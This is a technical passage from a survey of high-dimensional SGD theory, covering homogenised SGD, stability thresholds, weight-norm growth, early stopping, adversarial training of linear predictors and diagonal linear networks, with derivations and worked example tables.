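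Increasing the step size can slow SGD down even while it remains stable. In the two-eigenvalue example, the loss eventually decays at rate 0.19 for γ = 1, 0.26 for γ = 1.5 and 0.15 for γ = 1.9. Near the stability threshold, noise undoes most of each step's progress. Paquette, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *SGD in the Large*, found a sharper transition for data with a continuous spread of eigenvalues. Up to a critical step size, SGD has the same exponential rate as gradient flow, set by the smallest eigenvalue, but beyond it noise slows the rate. For uncorrelated Gaussian inputs with four examples per weight, their formula puts the critical step size at two-thirds of the stability threshold, which is close to the fastest step size.

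The long-run effect of noise on the risk also depends on whether the model can fit its training data. If gradient flow ends at zero training loss, the noise vanishes, and a stable SGD run ends with the same risk as gradient flow even at constant step size. Otherwise, the risk stays above the gradient-flow value by an amount proportional to the final training loss. Letting γ(t) fall to zero removes that excess, provided the accumulated step size still grows without bound.

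Agarwala and Pennington (2024), in *High dimensional analysis reveals conservative sharpening and a stochastic edge of stability*, extend the threshold to neural networks by approximating the network with a linear model around its current weights. The counterpart of H/n is the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that measures how much a weight change that alters one output also alters the others. With step size η and batch size B, their noise measure is roughly η times the trace of that kernel, divided by 2B. In linear regression with B = 1, it reduces to γ tr(H)/(2n).

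In experiments on networks trained with small batches, the measure rose and then settled near 1. The trace formula underestimates the noise, and by a large amount when an eigenvalue is close to 2/η or a few examples dominate an eigenvector. The network's linear approximation also changes during training, so the threshold is a useful diagnostic for networks but has not been proved for them.

### What the theorem requires and guarantees

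*SGD in the Large* had already derived the Volterra equation for the training loss, but only for data whose distribution is unchanged by any rotation. Paquette and colleagues replaced this symmetry with conditions on a fixed data matrix:

- The numbers of examples and weights are polynomially related, meaning that n lies between d^α and d^(1/α) for some α between 0 and 1. They need not be proportional.
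- The largest singular value of A and the length of y stay bounded as the problem grows.
- The left singular vectors of A, which have one entry per example, are spread out, so that no few examples dominate a direction. The labels must not align too closely with any of these vectors.
- The initial weights are not concentrated on special directions of the data. Starting at zero is always allowed, and so is a random start of bounded length.
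- The step size follows a bounded, continuous schedule γ(k/n) at step k. The schedule n/(n + k) qualifies, but the textbook schedule 1/k does not.

The statistic must also have bounded coefficients and not single out particular examples. The training loss and the squared norm meet these requirements whenever the other conditions hold. The risk does too if the inputs are drawn independently from a distribution in which quadratic expressions such as xᵀTx stay close to their means.

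Under these conditions, if SGD and homogenised SGD run independently from the same start over a fixed time horizon, the largest gap between their values of the statistic is at most a negative power of d, except with a probability that shrinks faster than any power of 1/d. The same holds for the gap between SGD and the deterministic curve Ω. The horizon must stay fixed as d grows, so the formulas for t → ∞ give the limit of the deterministic curve but do not by themselves establish how SGD behaves over an unlimited run.

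Homogenised SGD can match the statistics of SGD without matching its weights, just as two runs of SGD can match each other's statistics but not weights. Let A be the identity matrix, so that each example involves exactly one weight, and set γ = 1 and δ = 0. The first time SGD draws an example, it moves the corresponding weight exactly to its target. At t = 1, about 37% of the weights are untouched and the rest are exactly right. In homogenised SGD at the same time, every weight has a continuous spread of possible values, so essentially none is untouched or exactly right. Both processes have 37% of their initial training loss, but homogenised SGD does not reproduce the fraction of untouched weights, which is not a quadratic statistic.

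Paquette and colleagues tested this concentration on Gaussian regression problems with n = 0.9d, label noise and a ridge parameter of 0.1. They ran SGD ten times at each problem size with step size γ = 0.8 and plotted half the squared distance from the true weights. The band containing 80% of the runs narrowed around the Volterra prediction as the problems grew. For inputs of length 1, this step size is 40% of the stability limit that applies without a ridge penalty, so the agreement does not depend on tiny steps. The risk varied more between runs than the training loss did, even at large sizes.

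The equations also worked on data that the proof doesn't cover. In another experiment, the team passed 4,000 images of handwritten digits through 2,000 fixed random ReLU units and trained only the output weights. The predicted training loss and test risk matched a single run of SGD. In simulations of a similar model on synthetic data at γ = 1.5, the predictions were least accurate at moderate n and in the middle of training.

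### Other losses and models with several outputs

For squared loss, the average squared error is twice the risk, which is why the loss itself sets the noise level. This is no longer true for logistic loss. Collins-Woodfin and colleagues therefore replace it with the average of s², the squared derivative of the loss with respect to the output. For streaming SGD on a model with one output, their version of homogenised SGD is

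dW = −γ∇R(W) dt + γ √(𝔼[s²] K/d) dB

where R is the risk. The framework covers generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, and multi-index models, whose outputs depend on a few weighted sums of the input. With several outputs, 𝔼[s²] becomes a small matrix.

Because the drift is no longer linear, the average path is not gradient flow and the Volterra equation for the loss is lost. A larger system of ordinary differential equations takes its place. For each eigenvector of K, with eigenvalue λᵢ, let wᵢ and βᵢ be the components of w and β along it. Define Qᵢ = d·wᵢ², mᵢ = d·wᵢβᵢ and Pᵢ = d·βᵢ². For Gaussian inputs, these obey

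dQᵢ/dt = −2γλᵢ(aQᵢ + bmᵢ) + γ²λᵢ 𝔼[s²]

dmᵢ/dt = −γλᵢ(amᵢ + bPᵢ)

The coefficients a, b and 𝔼[s²] are the same for every eigenvector. They depend only on eigenvalue-weighted averages of Qᵢ, mᵢ and Pᵢ, because those averages determine the joint distribution of the model's output and the true signal. For squared loss, a = 1 and b = −1. If all eigenvalues are 1, averaging over i gives a closed pair of equations for the squared norm and the overlap. Otherwise the number of equations grows with d, but standard numerical methods solve them efficiently.

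The extension needs new assumptions. The inputs must be Gaussian, with any covariance whose largest eigenvalue is bounded. The loss must not grow too fast, and both 𝔼[s²] and the gradient of the risk must vary smoothly with the covariances of the outputs. The guarantee holds only until the norm passes a chosen bound, which can happen in phase retrieval. The norm cannot blow up in finite time if the slope of the loss grows at most linearly with the output, as it does for logistic loss. The theorem does not cover repeated use of stored examples, because a finite data set is not Gaussian.

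There is still a stability condition based on the trace. Write u = ⟨w, x⟩ for the output and v = ⟨β, x⟩ for the true signal. If β minimises the risk, the squared distance ‖w − β‖² falls as long as

γ < 2 𝔼[(u − v)s] / (𝔼[s²] tr(K)/d)

For noiseless squared loss the two expectations are equal, which gives γ tr(K)/(2d) < 1. For logistic loss they change as the weights move, so the threshold changes during training. Collins-Woodfin and colleagues tested the role of the trace on noiseless logistic regression with d = 1,000, using covariance matrices with the same average eigenvalue of 1 but different largest eigenvalues. For every matrix, the distance from the true weights at t = 30 exceeded its starting value once γ passed about 12, but the best step size below that point depended on the largest eigenvalue.

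The approach also extends to diagonal linear networks and adversarial training, where the norm affects the training signal itself.

### Gradient clipping and momentum

Clipping shortens any gradient whose length exceeds a chosen limit. *A Clipped Trip* (Marshall, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) derives homogenised SGD for streaming least squares with clipping. Clipping adds two factors between 0 and 1 to the equation, μ multiplying the drift and ν multiplying the noise covariance. For Gaussian inputs, μ is the fraction of examples whose gradients are not clipped. The factor ν is the average squared error after clipping, divided by its value before clipping.

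With clipping, the largest step size that still lowers the risk is μ/ν times as large. When inputs are uncorrelated, progress at the best step size is μ²/ν times as fast. If the prediction errors are Gaussian and are clipped at one standard deviation, then μ = 0.68 and ν = 0.52, so the stable range of step sizes grows by 32% while the best possible progress falls by 10%. Marshall and colleagues prove that clipping never speeds up training when the label noise is Gaussian, but that it can when a few examples have very large errors. The learning curve with clipping therefore depends on the whole distribution of the label noise, not only on its variance as in ordinary least squares.

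The error bound uses the intrinsic dimension, tr(K) divided by the largest eigenvalue of K, instead of the number of weights, d. If a few directions account for most of the variance, the intrinsic dimension can be far smaller than d, and the deterministic curve may be inaccurate even for a model with many weights.

Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running average of recent ones. With a momentum parameter of 0.9, the average covers about ten steps, whereas learning takes a number of steps proportional to d. When d is large, the weights therefore barely change over the steps being averaged. Everett and Paquette (2026) recount in *Dynamics of Stochastic Momentum with Sparse Updates in High Dimensions* that, for this reason, ordinary momentum often reduces to SGD with a rescaled learning rate in the high-dimensional limit.

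Momentum remains in the limit only if its memory grows to be comparable to the time needed for learning. Everett and Paquette analyse this case for inputs that are entirely zero on most examples, a simplified model of rare words in a language model. Their equation needs a second random vector for the running average, and the expected squared error then behaves like that of a damped spring driven by noise. The mean squared lengths of the error and the running average, together with the overlap between the two, form a closed system.

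When gradient noise limits the step size, momentum does not change the stability threshold. Momentum raises the threshold only when curvature is the limit, which happens with large batches. If there is label noise, and SGD with and without momentum use step sizes that lead to the same final risk, momentum can converge up to about twice as fast, but only when its memory is close to the value at which the dynamics begin to oscillate.

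## How the norm evolves in least squares

Once the Volterra equation is solved for the training loss, one more integral gives any other quadratic statistic, the simplest of which is the squared norm. As before, there are n stored examples, the Hessian H has eigenvalues λⱼ, the step size is γ, and one unit of time is n steps. There is no ridge penalty unless stated.

### The norm formula

Half the squared norm, ½‖w‖², has second derivative 1 in every direction. Putting it into the general formula of Paquette and colleagues and doubling both sides gives

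‖w(t)‖² = ‖w_GF(t)‖² + (2γ²/n) ∫₀ᵗ Σⱼ λⱼ exp(−2γλⱼ(t − s)) Ψ(s) ds

Here w_GF(t) is the gradient-flow solution at time γt, and Ψ(s) is the deterministic training loss. The second term is the excess norm. Its integrand is nonnegative, so the norm of SGD is never below that of gradient flow at the same integrated step size, here γt. Gradient flow can easily have the larger norm if it runs longer than SGD.

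A similar inequality holds in any dimension, because the average SGD iterate on a squared loss follows full-batch gradient descent, just as the average of homogenised SGD follows gradient flow. The average squared norm of a random vector is the squared norm of its average plus its total variance, so the average squared norm under SGD is at least the squared norm under gradient descent, although a single run can have a smaller norm.

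The same variance adds to the squared distance from any fixed point, including the true weights β. The excess norm therefore equals the extra squared error relative to gradient flow, whether or not the features are correlated. The risk increases by a different amount, because it multiplies the squared error in each direction by the variance of fresh inputs along it. Excess norm in a direction where inputs barely vary therefore adds little to the risk.

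The earlier example with two eigenvalues shows how the excess develops. Half the eigenvalues are 1.9 and half are 0.1, some weight vector fits every label, γ = 1, and the training loss is e^(−0.19t). If training starts from zero, the formula gives:

| Time t | Squared norm, gradient flow | Squared norm, SGD | Excess norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 1.61 | 2.04 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 4.52 | 4.74 | 0.22 |
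| 30 | 9.56 | 9.57 | 0.01 |

At t = 1, noise accounts for more than half of the squared norm, and about 84% of that contribution is in the fast directions. By t = 10, most of the remaining noise contribution is in the slow directions, where it decays more slowly. Both squared norms approach that of the solution, 10.53, so nearly all of the growth after t = 1 comes from fitting the labels.

### The excess that remains

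Suppose that γ is constant and the training loss settles at Ψ(∞). In a direction with a positive eigenvalue, the integral of λⱼ exp(−2γλⱼu) over all u > 0 is 1/(2γ), whatever the eigenvalue. A direction with eigenvalue zero contributes nothing, because no stored example has a component along it. The number of positive eigenvalues is the rank of the data matrix, so

excess norm → γ · (rank/n) · Ψ(∞)

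Because the eigenvalue cancels, every direction in the span of the data ends with the same variance, γΨ(∞)/n, where Ψ(∞)/n is the average training loss per example. With a ridge penalty δ, the sum of λⱼ/(λⱼ + δ) replaces the rank in the total variance, so directions with small eigenvalues have less variance.

For uncorrelated Gaussian inputs with coordinates of variance one, label noise σ² and more examples than weights, the limit becomes

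γσ²(1 − d/n)/(2 − γ)

As n/d grows, the contribution of sampling noise to the squared norm approaches its streaming value, γσ²/(2 − γ). With σ² = 1, γ = 1 and n = 2d, sampling noise adds 0.5, less than the 1 that gradient flow adds by fitting some of the label noise.

The excess norm falls to zero as n approaches d, where the model can fit every label. More generally, if the model interpolates the data, meaning that its training loss reaches zero, then Ψ(∞) = 0 and the excess norm vanishes at any stable constant step size. From a zero start, SGD and gradient flow then both reach the interpolating weight vector with the smallest norm.

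### Why the noise does not regularise

*Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?* (Paquette, Paquette and colleagues, 2022) shows that in least squares, SGD's noise cannot lower the average risk below that of gradient flow at the same integrated step size. SGD's weights spread randomly around the gradient-flow path, and if the risk is a convex function of the weights, its average over that spread is at least its value on the path. SGD therefore overfits whenever gradient flow does. The result also holds when the test inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs, as long as the risk is convex. For least squares, this rules out the common explanation that SGD succeeds because its noise steers training toward solutions that generalise better.

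Zou, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Bounds of Multi-Pass SGD for Least Squares in the Interpolation Regime*, reach the same conclusion without a high-dimensional limit. When the model can interpolate its data, the average excess risk of SGD equals that of gradient descent with the same step size and number of steps, plus a positive term for the fluctuations. SGD still needs less computation, because each of its steps uses one example's gradient instead of n. If the eigenvalues of the input covariance fall as i⁻², their bounds imply that SGD needs roughly √n times as many steps as gradient descent to reach the same order of risk, but only about 1/√n as many gradient evaluations.

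These results compare two ways of training repeatedly on the same examples. One-pass SGD can do better than either. In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) construct a problem with one useful direction of variance n^(−0.9) and at least n² other directions of tiny variance. Even with the best stopping time, gradient descent's excess risk falls no faster than n^(−0.2), while one-pass SGD's falls at least as fast as (log n)/n.

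Gradient descent does badly here because it can fit the stored labels partly through the many useless directions, which leaves part of the useful weight unlearned. In one-pass SGD, the unlearned part still contributes to the prediction error on each new example, so SGD can keep learning it. The construction depends on a great many weak directions. When the eigenvalues follow a power law that falls faster than 1/i, Wu and colleagues prove that gradient descent with a well-chosen stopping time is at most a constant factor worse than one-pass SGD.

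### Implicit conditioning

Paquette and colleagues explain the speed of SGD separately, through what they call implicit conditioning. Full-batch gradient descent must use a step small enough for the direction with the largest eigenvalue, so it makes slow progress along the direction with the smallest. The number of passes it needs is proportional to the condition number κ = λ_max/λ_min. In high dimension, the trace of H limits the step size of SGD instead, so the number of passes depends on the averaged condition number κ̄, which is the average tr(H)/n divided by λ_min.

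A few very large eigenvalues raise κ much more than κ̄. Suppose the largest eigenvalue is 100, tr(H)/n is 1 and the smallest eigenvalue is 0.1. Then κ is 1,000 and κ̄ is 10. With well-tuned momentum, the full-batch method needs fewer passes, and their number scales with √κ. Here √κ is about 32, which is still larger than κ̄, so SGD keeps its advantage. If the largest eigenvalue is only 2 and the other values stay the same, √κ is about 4.5, and the full-batch method with momentum has the advantage.

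Paquette and colleagues define the implicit-conditioning ratio as κ̄/√κ, where values below 1 favour SGD over momentum. The ratio is 0.32 in the first case and 2.2 in the second. It favoured SGD for most of the image data sets they examined, but tended to favour momentum for uncorrelated Gaussian data.

They also trained a two-layer network on 500 photographs of cars and planes, using two activation functions, one chosen to put the ratio above 1 and the other below. The ratio changed during training but stayed on the same side of 1 in both cases, and it correctly indicated which method would converge faster. Two settings of one small network are limited evidence for nonlinear models, which the theory does not cover.

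Implicit conditioning complicates experiments on regularisation. After a fixed number of passes, SGD may have a lower test risk than gradient descent because it is further along in training, even though its noise slightly increases the risk. Its norm may also be larger for the same reason. Separating the effects of noise and speed requires comparing SGD and gradient descent at the same integrated step size.

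### One norm curve with two meanings

Norm growth can be harmful even without sampling noise. An example is gradient flow from zero in two directions, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, where the true weights are (1, 0) but the weights that best fit the training labels are (1, 2). Label noise shifts each fitted weight by the noise component in that direction divided by √λ, where λ is the eigenvalue, so a small component of 0.2 causes an error of 2 when λ = 0.01.

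The two weights at time t are 1 − e⁻ᵗ and 2(1 − e^(−0.01t)). The last column of the table is for the case where the true weights are instead (1, 2) and the same labels contain no noise.

| Time t | Squared norm | Squared error, true weights (1, 0) | Squared error, true weights (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 4.06 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 3.62 |
| 100 | 2.60 | 1.60 | 0.54 |
| ∞ | 5.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

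If the true weights are (1, 0), the norm's growth up to t = 5 is almost all learning, and its later growth is almost all overfitting. If the true weights are (1, 2), the later growth is also learning. The training data are the same in both cases, as are the learned weights, the norm and the training loss at every moment, so no rule based only on these quantities can distinguish the late learning from the overfitting.

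Squared error measures risk here if fresh inputs vary equally in both directions. A training set can still have a small eigenvalue in one direction by chance, particularly when the number of examples is close to the number of weights. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, found that overfitting from long training is worst when these two numbers are equal, because the smallest positive eigenvalues are then closest to zero. If fresh inputs also had variance 0.01 in the second direction, an error of 1.6 there would add only 0.008 to the risk.

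### Early stopping

Weak directions are where label noise does the most damage, and gradient descent learns them last. Stopping early can therefore keep most of the signal and leave out most of the noise. Advani and Saxe work out the trade-off for random true weights of variance s² and label noise of variance σ². The average squared error in a direction with eigenvalue λ is

s² e^(−2λt) + (σ²/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))²

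The first term measures the signal not yet learned, and the second measures the noise already fitted. Their sum is smallest at t = (1/λ) log(1 + r), where r = λs²/σ². At that time, the average squared weight is s²r/(1 + r).

The right norm to stop at therefore depends on data quality. For λ = 1 and s² = 1, the best squared weight is 0.5 when signal and noise have equal variance, and 0.91 when the signal variance is ten times the noise variance. Advani and Saxe point out that a model trained on more informative features can have both a larger norm and a lower risk than one trained on poorer features.

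Directions with different eigenvalues have different best stopping times, so any single stopping time is a compromise. Even so, in an example with s²/σ² = 5, Advani and Saxe found that the best stopping time gave a risk within 3% of the risk under the best ridge penalty, which is optimal in their setting. *The Implicit Regularization of Stochastic Gradient Flow for Least Squares* (2020) reports numerical examples in which a continuous-time version of SGD, stopped at the best time, had a risk 1.0032 times that of the best ridge solution.

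Early stopping is a kind of norm penalty. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova, 2024) shows that if gradient descent starts from zero, stopping it after any number of steps gives the solution to a ridge problem with a separate penalty for each eigenvector, whereas ordinary ridge regression uses the same penalty for all of them. For gradient flow stopped at time t, the penalty on an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is λ/(e^(λt) − 1). In the example with two directions, stopping at t = 5 corresponds to a penalty of 0.007 on the strong direction and 0.195 on the weak one.

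Sonthalia and colleagues also prove that stopping early helps on average if the full run would take every direction past its own best point. If the step sizes shrink too quickly, the run may never get that far, in which case stopping sooner has no benefit.

The best stopping time depends on s² and σ², which are usually unknown. The discrepancy principle, a classical stopping rule, needs only the size of the label noise. It stops training when the residual, the vector of training errors, is about as long as the noise vector. After that, any further drop in training loss is likely to come from fitting noise.

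In the two-direction example with true weights (1, 0), the noise vector has length 0.2. Stopping when the residual falls to 1.1 times that length ends training at t ≈ 2.3, with a squared error of 0.012. The lowest error on this path is about 0.006, at t ≈ 3.3. If the true weights are (1, 2), the noise level is zero and the rule correctly never stops training. Telling these two cases apart requires knowing the noise level, because the norm curve does not distinguish them.

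For SGD with a constant step size, the sampling noise affects both the weights and the residual that triggers the rule. Jahn, Pillaud-Vivien and Schertzer (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Early Stopping for SGD via the Discrepancy Principle*, prove that the rule still works. It stops at the first step where

‖residual‖ ≤ C × (known bound on the length of the noise vector)

The sampling noise can raise the expected squared residual by a factor of up to about 1/(1 − ν). Here ν is γ tr(H)/(2n) multiplied by a factor of at least 1 that measures how unevenly the data's singular vectors are spread over the examples. The theorem requires ν to be at most ¼ and the safety factor C to exceed 1/(1 − ν), which is 4/3 when ν = ¼. If C is too close to 1, SGD may stop very late or not at all.

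Under these conditions, the average squared distance from the true weights at the stopping time has the best possible dependence on the noise level, up to a constant, if the singular vectors are spread out enough and the data have an eigenvalue of about the right size. The eigenvalues must fall at least as fast as a power law steeper than 1/j. The true weights must be concentrated mainly in the strong directions, though greater concentration improves the theorem's guarantee only up to a limit. The stopping rule does not use the degree of concentration.

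Jahn and colleagues measure success by distance from the true weights. Sonthalia and colleagues caution that rules based on this distance target a different quantity from the risk on fresh data, which gives less weight to errors in weak directions.

### Norm growth under power laws

In many data sets, the eigenvalues of the input covariance fall roughly as a power law, and the norm can then grow for a very long time while the model keeps improving. The growth rate below comes from a direct calculation rather than a published theorem.

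Consider streaming SGD with steps small enough for its noise to be negligible, and let t be the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Let the i-th eigenvalue of the input covariance be i^(−a) and the i-th squared true weight be i^(−b). Starting from zero, gradient flow on the risk gives

‖w(t)‖² = Σᵢ i^(−b) (1 − exp(−t i^(−a)))²

excess risk = ½ Σᵢ i^(−a−b) exp(−2t i^(−a))

Direction i is learned at about t = i^a, so by time t the model has learned roughly the first t^(1/a) directions. If b is below 1, adding up their squared true weights gives a total proportional to t^((1−b)/a). The directions not yet learned add only an amount of the same order. The excess risk comes mainly from those later directions, and if a + b is above 1, their sum is proportional to t^(−(a+b−1)/a). In short:

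- squared norm ∝ t^((1−b)/a)
- excess risk ∝ t^(−(a+b−1)/a)

For a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, the exponents are 1/3 for the squared norm and −2/3 for the excess risk. Training 1,000 times as long multiplies the squared norm by 10 and divides the excess risk by 100, while the generalisation gap stays at zero.

The condition a + b > 1 keeps the initial risk finite, while b < 1 means that the true weights would have infinite norm in infinite dimension. Both can hold because the later weights multiply inputs of very small variance. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026) likewise assumes, for one-pass SGD, that the signal has finite variance but not that the true weights have finite norm. If b > 1, the norm levels off even in infinite dimension.

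Ferbach, Everett and colleagues (2025) provide a check on half of this calculation in *Dimension-Adapted Momentum Outscales SGD*. They study a related model that passes power-law inputs through a random projection. One component of its loss decays with the same exponent as the excess risk here, and the squared distance from the start to the solution also grows with dimension exactly when b is below 1.

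With finitely many weights, both power laws end at about t = d^a, when the model starts to fit its weakest direction. For d = 10,000 and the exponents above, this happens at about t = 1,000,000, and the squared norm levels off near 199. The excess risk then falls exponentially. *Stochastic Optimization Under Power-Law Spectra* (2026) describes the same change for least squares, where the power law lasts only until about t = 1/λ_min.

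With a constant step size η, label noise adds a variance of about ησ²/2 in each direction that SGD has learned, and the number of such directions grows as t^(1/a). The noise part of the squared norm therefore grows as ησ²t^(1/a), which for b between 0 and 1 is faster than the growth from learning. With a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, for example, the noise part grows as t^(2/3) and the signal part as t^(1/3). However small the step size, noise dominates the norm after enough time if d is large enough. When a is above 1, the extra risk from this noise stays bounded, at about ησ²/4 times the sum of the eigenvalues, so the norm can keep growing long after the risk has stopped changing.

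## Models in which the norm changes the training signal

In least squares, the training loss determines how the weight norm moves, but the norm does not affect the loss. In two other models, the norm also affects training. The loss in adversarial training contains the norm explicitly, and in a diagonal linear network the norm determines how far each example moves the predictor. In both models, sampling noise can leave the weights with a smaller norm than gradient flow would, which cannot happen on average in least squares.

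### A loss that contains the norm

Adversarial training prepares a model for deliberately altered inputs. Before each step, an adversary shifts the input by whichever vector of length at most ε raises the loss most. For a linear predictor, the worst shift points along w or −w and changes the output by ε‖w‖, in the direction that makes the error larger. If the original prediction error is e, the squared loss becomes

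½(|e| + ε‖w‖)²

The shift is tiny compared with the input, whose length is about √d, but it changes the output by an amount comparable to the output's own size. A random shift of the same length would change the output by only about ε‖w‖/√d.

For Gaussian inputs, e has variance 2R, where R is the ordinary risk, so the average of |e| is c√(2R), with c = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. Averaging the loss gives the adversarial risk that Sabelli analyses for streaming SGD:

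A = R + cε‖w‖√(2R) + ½ε²‖w‖²

At a fixed ordinary risk, adversarial risk increases with the norm, but the smallest norm does not minimize adversarial risk overall. With uncorrelated inputs, no label noise, ‖β‖ = 1 and ε = 1, the adversarial risk is 0.50 at both w = 0 and w = β, and 0.45 at w = β/2.

### Ridge regression with a moving penalty

Differentiating A gives a multiple of the ordinary gradient plus a multiple of w. Both multiples depend on the weights only through one ratio, ρ = ‖w‖/√(2R). The drift is therefore that of ridge regression with an effective step size and an effective penalty:

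γ_eff = γ(1 + cερ)

δ_eff = (ε² + cε/ρ)/(1 + cερ)

When the norm is small relative to the error, the penalty is large and the step size is close to γ. As the error falls and ρ grows, the step size rises and the penalty falls. Homogenised SGD for this problem is

dW = −γ_eff(∇R(W) + δ_eff W) dt + γ √((2/d) A(W) K) dB

The noise depends on the adversarial risk, because SGD's updates use the perturbed errors. Ordinary ridge regression with the same changing step size and penalty has the same drift, but its noise variance is about 10% lower when ερ = 1 and up to 36% lower when ερ is very large. Sabelli proves that, over a fixed time, the risks and squared norms of the two models differ by at most a constant times ε²(½ − 1/π), if these stay bounded and away from zero.

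Let Q be the squared norm and λⱼ the eigenvalues of K. For constant γ, the deterministic curves obey two coupled Volterra equations:

R(t) = R₀(t) + (γ²/d) ∫₀ᵗ Σⱼ λⱼ² Dⱼ(t, s) A(s) ds

Q(t) = Q₀(t) + (2γ²/d) ∫₀ᵗ Σⱼ λⱼ Dⱼ(t, s) A(s) ds

Dⱼ(t, s) = exp(−2 ∫ₛᵗ γ_eff(λⱼ + δ_eff) du)

R₀ and Q₀ are the risk and squared norm of a path that follows the drift without the noise term. In least squares, this path is gradient flow, which can be computed in advance. Here, γ_eff and δ_eff depend on the actual ratio ρ, including noise, so the two equations must be solved together. Setting ε = 0 removes ρ and recovers the ordinary streaming equations.

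### The final norm

If ρ settles to a constant, so do the step size and the penalty. The average weight along eigenvector j then tends to its ridge value, λⱼβⱼ/(λⱼ + δ_eff), and the final squared norm and risk satisfy

Q = Q_ridge + (γ²A/(dγ_eff)) Σⱼ λⱼ/(λⱼ + δ_eff)

R = R_ridge + (γ²A/(2dγ_eff)) Σⱼ λⱼ²/(λⱼ + δ_eff)

Since ρ² = Q/(2R), these combine into a single fixed-point equation for ρ. Sabelli describes SGD as converging to the ridge solution, which is true of the average of each weight, but the squared norm also includes the noise term.

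Sabelli proves that, without label noise, the fixed point is unique unless ε is very large compared with the square root of the smallest positive eigenvalue. Sabelli assumes that ρ converges and proves only that it stays between positive bounds, although it did converge in simulations with various step sizes, radii and power-law data.

For very small steps and no label noise, the solution depends on where ε falls relative to two thresholds. Below the lower threshold, the penalty vanishes and training recovers the true weights β. Between the thresholds, training ends at a ridge solution with a finite penalty. Above the upper threshold, the penalty is infinite and the weights go to zero. For uncorrelated inputs, the thresholds are √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and √(π/2) ≈ 1.25. In the earlier example with eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1, they are about 0.35 and 1.69 if the squared true weights are split equally between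 the two groups. Shrinkage starts at a smaller ε in this example because fitting the signal in the weak directions takes large weights and improves accuracy only a little.

Solving the fixed-point equation for uncorrelated inputs, ‖β‖ = 1, no label noise and γ = 0.5 gives:

| Radius ε | Squared norm, small steps | Squared norm, SGD | Average weights, SGD | Adversarial risk, small steps | Adversarial risk, SGD |
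|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.88β | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50β | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.22β | 0.50 | 0.77 |

At ε = 0.5, noise lowers the norm because it keeps the ordinary risk above zero, which keeps ρ finite and the penalty positive, at about 0.13. The penalty cuts the squared length of the average weights from 1 to 0.78, and the noise itself adds back only 0.03. At ε = 1.5, noise keeps the weights from collapsing to zero. At ε = 1, the penalty is 1 at every stable step size, so noise raises the norm without changing the average weights.

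At ε = 0.5, large steps give a lower norm than small steps but a higher adversarial risk. At ε = 1, any step size above about 0.2 gives a higher adversarial risk than setting all the weights to zero.

### Why no constant step size guarantees descent

In least squares without label noise, the errors and the gradient noise both vanish at w = β, so any constant γ below the stability threshold, 2d/tr(K), keeps bringing the weights closer to β. Under adversarial training, the adversary can create an error of size ε‖w‖ on every example if w is not zero, and the predictor misses the signal if w is zero. The adversarial risk and the gradient noise are therefore both positive, even at the risk's minimiser w*.

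The squared distance to w* changes at rate

−2γ⟨w − w*, ∇A⟩ + 2γ²A tr(K)/d

It decreases only when

γ < ⟨w − w*, ∇A⟩ / (A tr(K)/d)

Near w*, the numerator tends to zero but the denominator does not, so every constant step size eventually exceeds the limit. In the example with ε = 1 and γ = 0.5, a run that starts at the minimiser, β/2, moves away from it, and its adversarial risk rises from 0.45 to 0.60.

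Sabelli shows that the adversarial risk is strongly convex for every ε above zero, so some step size gives descent at every point except the minimizer. The step size that reduces the distance to the minimizer fastest is half the upper limit for descent. Computing it requires knowing both β and w*, so it is useful only as a benchmark for practical schedules.

### Diagonal linear networks

A diagonal linear network has two trained weights, uᵢ and vᵢ, for each input coordinate, and its output is

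(1/√d) Σᵢ (uᵢ² − vᵢ²)xᵢ

García Malaxechebarría and colleagues study streaming SGD on a model with effective weights θᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², where uᵢ and vᵢ are the trained weights. Because the trained weights enter through their squares, the average SGD path no longer follows gradient flow. The trained weights are of order one, so the natural measure of their length is the average squared norm per coordinate, S = (1/d)Σᵢ(uᵢ² + vᵢ²).

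Suppose that the inputs are independent with variances λᵢ and that there is no label noise. Write eᵢ = θᵢ − βᵢ for the error in an effective weight. The risk is R = (1/4d)Σᵢλᵢeᵢ², and one SGD step is

uᵢ ← uᵢ(1 − zᵢ)

vᵢ ← vᵢ(1 + zᵢ)

where zᵢ = (γ/d)⟨e, x⟩xᵢ. Homogenised SGD has the same structure:

duᵢ = −γλᵢeᵢuᵢ dt − 2γ√(λᵢR) uᵢ dBᵢ

dvᵢ = γλᵢeᵢvᵢ dt + 2γ√(λᵢR) vᵢ dBᵢ

The noise is multiplicative, so it has a larger effect on larger weights and none on a weight at zero. A single Brownian motion Bᵢ drives both weights of a pair in opposite directions.

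The concentration theorem requires a diagonal covariance matrix and weights that stay bounded. Even then, the deterministic limit is a partial integro-differential equation instead of a system of ordinary differential equations, because the statistics involve products of functions of u, v, β and the covariance. Correlated inputs add a term to the noise, but simulations by García Malaxechebarría and colleagues suggest that the curves still concentrate.

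### Curvature is a norm

The trace of the Hessian, the sum of the risk's second derivatives with respect to each weight, is a common measure of the sharpness of the loss around the current weights. For this network, the second derivatives with respect to uᵢ and vᵢ are

λᵢ(2uᵢ² + eᵢ)/d and λᵢ(2vᵢ² − eᵢ)/d

The errors cancel in the sum, which gives

tr(∇²R) = (2/d) Σᵢ λᵢ(uᵢ² + vᵢ²)

This holds everywhere, not only at a minimum. The trace is a squared norm weighted by the input variances, and it is exactly 2S for uncorrelated inputs of variance one. García Malaxechebarría and colleagues plot the trace during training as a measure of curvature, so their plots are also norm curves. In this model, SGD moves to a flatter region exactly when it shortens the weights.

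The trace also affects stability. Near a solution with zero risk, linearising the equations for uncorrelated inputs gives the stability condition γS < 1, or equivalently γ tr(∇²R)/2 < 1. This has the same form as the least-squares condition, but here the trace changes with the weights.

### How noise shortens the weights

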